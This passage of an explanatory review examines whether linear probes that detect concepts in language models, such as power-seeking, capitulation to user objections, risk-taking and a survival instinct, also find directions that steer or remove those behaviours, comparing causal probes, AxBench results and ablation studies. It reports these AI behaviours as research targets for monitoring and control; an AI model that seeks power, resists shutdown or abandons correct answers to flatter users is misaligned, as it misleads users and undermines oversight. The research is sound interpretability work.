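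A probe's accuracy measures none of the three. In experiments with 50 concepts and four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the output was sensitive to very few directions. The effective number of influential directions, which gives less weight to directions with less influence, had a median between 23 and 47 depending on the model, or about 1% of the number of coordinates. Mean differences had 90% more capacity than random directions, while linear probes had only 38% more.

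The influential directions also varied between contexts. Shafran and Geva computed the best direction for promoting a concept in one context and tried it in another, where it achieved at most about 40% as much alignment as that context's own best direction. A probe uses the same weights for every question, so its direction may detect power-seeking across all of them but influence the answer to only some.

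They then trained what they call causal probes. For each concept, they averaged the network's sensitivity over many examples and over the current and next seven tokens, and found the 128 directions with the greatest influence on the output. They trained a linear probe as usual, but after each training step they projected its weights onto the space spanned by those directions, so the probe could no longer use information that had little effect on the output.

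The restriction lowered median detection accuracy only slightly, from 93.8% for ordinary probes to 90.4% for causal probes. Shafran and Geva then steered with both kinds and had a language model rate the text for concept expression and fluency. The causal probes' median improvement over ordinary probes was 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama.

This is good evidence that ordinary probes include directions the model barely responds to, and that probes don't need those directions. Causal probes are less impressive for steering, because they often only matched the mean difference, which needs no sensitivity calculations. Restricting a probe to 128 directions might also help by reducing overfitting, regardless of those directions' downstream effects. A comparison with a probe restricted to the 128 directions of greatest variance would help test this. The method would also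 need adapting for power-seeking in free text, where no fixed set of tokens expresses the behaviour.

### The gap on a larger benchmark

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, measured detection and steering for 500 concepts at each of four model layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. They trained each method on 144 examples per concept. For steering, a language model rated concept expression, relevance and fluency, and the overall score combined the ratings in the same way as in the side-effect study by Yang and colleagues, on a scale from 0 to 2. They chose the strength for each concept on half of the test instructions and scored the method on the other half. These are averages over the four layers:

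| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first three methods showed no statistically significant difference in how well they detected concepts, but their steering scores differed by a factor of more than five. Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, did much worse than probes at detection but better at steering. Wu and colleagues also chose each autoencoder direction by how well it detected the concept. This raised the autoencoders' detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but lowered their steering score from 0.165 to 0.157.

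A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914 on this benchmark, so a probe's score of 0.94 gives little reason to think that it has found how the model represents the concept. The concept was also correlated with authorship in the training data. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept and the Gemma model wrote those without it, so a direction could partly encode which model wrote the text. That may have weakened both the probe and the mean difference as steering vectors, but it doesn't explain the gap between them, since both used the same data.

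ReFT-r1 shows that one direction can be good at both detection and steering. The direction is trained both to detect a concept and to make responses that contain the concept more probable when the vector is added. ReFT-r1 nearly matched the probe at detection and steered more than five times as well.

### Do more accurate probes find directions the model uses?

A probe direction may fail to control behaviour because the probe isn't accurate enough. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) argue for something close to this in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*. They studied capitulation, in which a model answers a trivia question correctly and then switches to a wrong answer when the user objects, for example by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

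They computed their direction as a mean difference, without training any weights. For each question on which a model sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm, they took its activations before giving in minus its activations before holding firm, then averaged these differences over questions. They tested the direction as a detector on questions left out of this average, and set in advance a minimum AUROC of 0.70 for a usable detector. Of eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, only the three with at least 7 billion passed.

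In three models, they removed the direction from the activations and counted how often the model still switched from a correct answer to a wrong one:

| Model | AUROC | Questions | Change in switches (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 97 | −2.1 | −5.9 to 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 177 | +1.4 | −2.0 to 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 150 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

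Removing the direction with an AUROC of 0.778 reduced switches from 17.8% to 13.0%. Removing either of the other two directions had no clear effect, although even the weakest had passed the significance test. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts whether the model uses its direction, and that statistical significance doesn't.

Three directions in three different models are limited evidence. If only one of them mattered, it would be the most accurate one a third of the time by chance. The estimates also don't follow the order of accuracy, since removing the least accurate direction reduced switches more than removing the second most accurate one. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so its direction might matter as much as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama result is a clearer contrast, but Llama's replies got stuck in repetition in 13%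 of conversations both with and without the removal. Qwen2.5-14B, with an AUROC of 0.720, would have been a fourth case, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed that run to save money.

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, reaches the opposite conclusion after studying one model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Yap wrote prompts to bring out or suppress five traits of AI agents and trained linear probes to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The probes took the output of a sparse autoencoder as input, and Yap used the autoencoder's dictionary to translate the probes' weights into steering vectors.

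Yap compared two of the traits, eagerness to use tools and willingness to take risks. Both probes read the same layer through the same autoencoder, and both were very accurate, with an $R^2$ of 0.792 for tool use and 0.795 for risk. Their directions were almost at right angles. Yap steered the model through 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. The tool-use vector changed the number of tool calls, not counting requests for help, by 0.39 standard deviations. The risk vector had an effect of 0.00 at its best setting, and Yap calls the risk direction "causally inert".

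That description goes too far. At a strength of 2, the risk vector sharply reduced requests for help. It also raised the share of tool calls that ran code or wrote files, Yap's own measure of risk-taking, by 0.40 standard deviations. Another of Yap's tables lists the risk vector's effect on tool calls at this strength as 0.26, which conflicts with 0.00 being its best result. The tool-use vector's effect at the same strength was 0.62. With 50 tasks per condition, each of these figures has a standard error of about 0.2, so the gap between the two vectors could be noise. The risk vector did mostly suppress behaviour. At the setting Yap reports, the model made no tool calls in 70% of tasks.

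The two studies also measured different things:

| | Aamir and Bin Adil | Yap |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Mean difference | Translated probe weights |
| Label | Whether the model gave in | Which kind of prompt it received |
| Accuracy | AUROC of 0.632 to 0.778 | $R^2$ of about 0.79 for both probes |
| Intervention | Removing the direction | Adding the direction |
| Behavioural measure | Switches to a wrong answer | Number and type of tool calls |
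| Sample | 97 to 177 questions in each of three models | 50 tasks per condition in one model |

For two classes of equal size whose scores follow bell curves, an $R^2$ of 0.79 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.997. Both of Yap's probes were therefore far more accurate than the best capitulation direction, at least by the usual measures. But recognising which prompt a model has received is easier than predicting whether it will give in to an objection, and an accurate probe for prompts may detect only their wording.

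The two conclusions would be compatible if accuracy were necessary for control but not sufficient. Capitulation directions below some level of accuracy would then have no effect, while accurate directions such as Yap's risk vector might or might not have one. AxBench is evidence against accuracy being necessary, because autoencoder directions with an AUROC of 0.695 steered better than probes at 0.940. So are the survival-instinct results of Hundia and colleagues, where steering changed many answers although the classes barely separated. Across Yap's five traits, the most accurate probe produced the largest effect, but among the probes in the middle, effect size didn't clearly follow accuracy. The evidence supports testing each direction for its effect, whatever its accuracy, and doesn't support any particular accuracy cut-off.

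### Removing a direction

The removal test asks whether a behaviour depends on what a direction carries. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the researcher replaces each activation with

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

which sets the activation's component along $u$ to zero and leaves everything at right angles to $u$ unchanged. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, but removal subtracts a different amount from each, depending on how much of the direction was there. If the model then seeks power less often on questions where it normally does, its behaviour depended at least partly on that component.

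Later layers can write the removed component back into the residual stream, so Aamir and Bin Adil removed it at three points in every layer. Even then, about three quarters of the switches remained in Qwen2.5-7B. The direction contributed to capitulation in that model, but the behaviour also had other causes.

The choice of direction matters as much for removal as for steering. In the formality example, removing the mean difference closes the gap between the class averages. Removing the filter only reduces the gap in the first coordinate from 4 to 1.56, so a model that relies on this coordinate would keep over a third of the difference. A researcher who removed only the probe's weights might wrongly conclude that power-seeking depends mostly on something else.

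Removal can also disturb the model in ways unrelated to the behaviour. If activations normally have components between 19 and 21 along $u$, setting those components to zero moves every activation about 20 units, far outside the normal range. Replacing each component with the average value also removes the differences between questions, while moving the activations much less. Removing random directions from the same model shows how much of the effect is general damage. Aamir and Bin Adil relied instead on the null result in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is a weaker control because a different model may be less affected by removal.

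Steering along a direction can change a behaviour even when removing the direction does not, and vice versa. Suppose two coordinates both tend to be high when the model accepts control of the charity's bank account, so a probe can detect power-seeking from either. If the model accepts when at least one is high, raising one makes it accept, but removing one changes nothing on questions where both are high. If it accepts only when both are high, removing one makes it decline, but raising one is not enough to make it accept. A third coordinate, which records that the offer involves money, might predict acceptance just as well even though neither raising nor removing it affects the answer. A coordinate can also control the answer without predicting it, because the later layers may be sensitive to a coordinate that hardly varies in unsteered runs.

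A steering test may also fail because of how the researcher applied the vector. In Yap's study, the autonomy vector changed tool calls by 1.01 standard deviations when Yap applied it both to the prompt and during generation, but by 0.02 when Yap used the same strength only during generation. Someone who had tried only the second method would have concluded that the direction didn't control autonomy.

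Aamir and Bin Adil propose steering as the natural follow-up to their removal test. If removing the capitulation direction makes Qwen2.5-7B switch answers less often, adding it should make the model switch more often. A null result would not overturn the removal finding, because capitulation might require a second condition that the vector doesn't supply. The follow-up should use questions on which the model rarely switches, since adding the vector can't increase switching much where it is already common.
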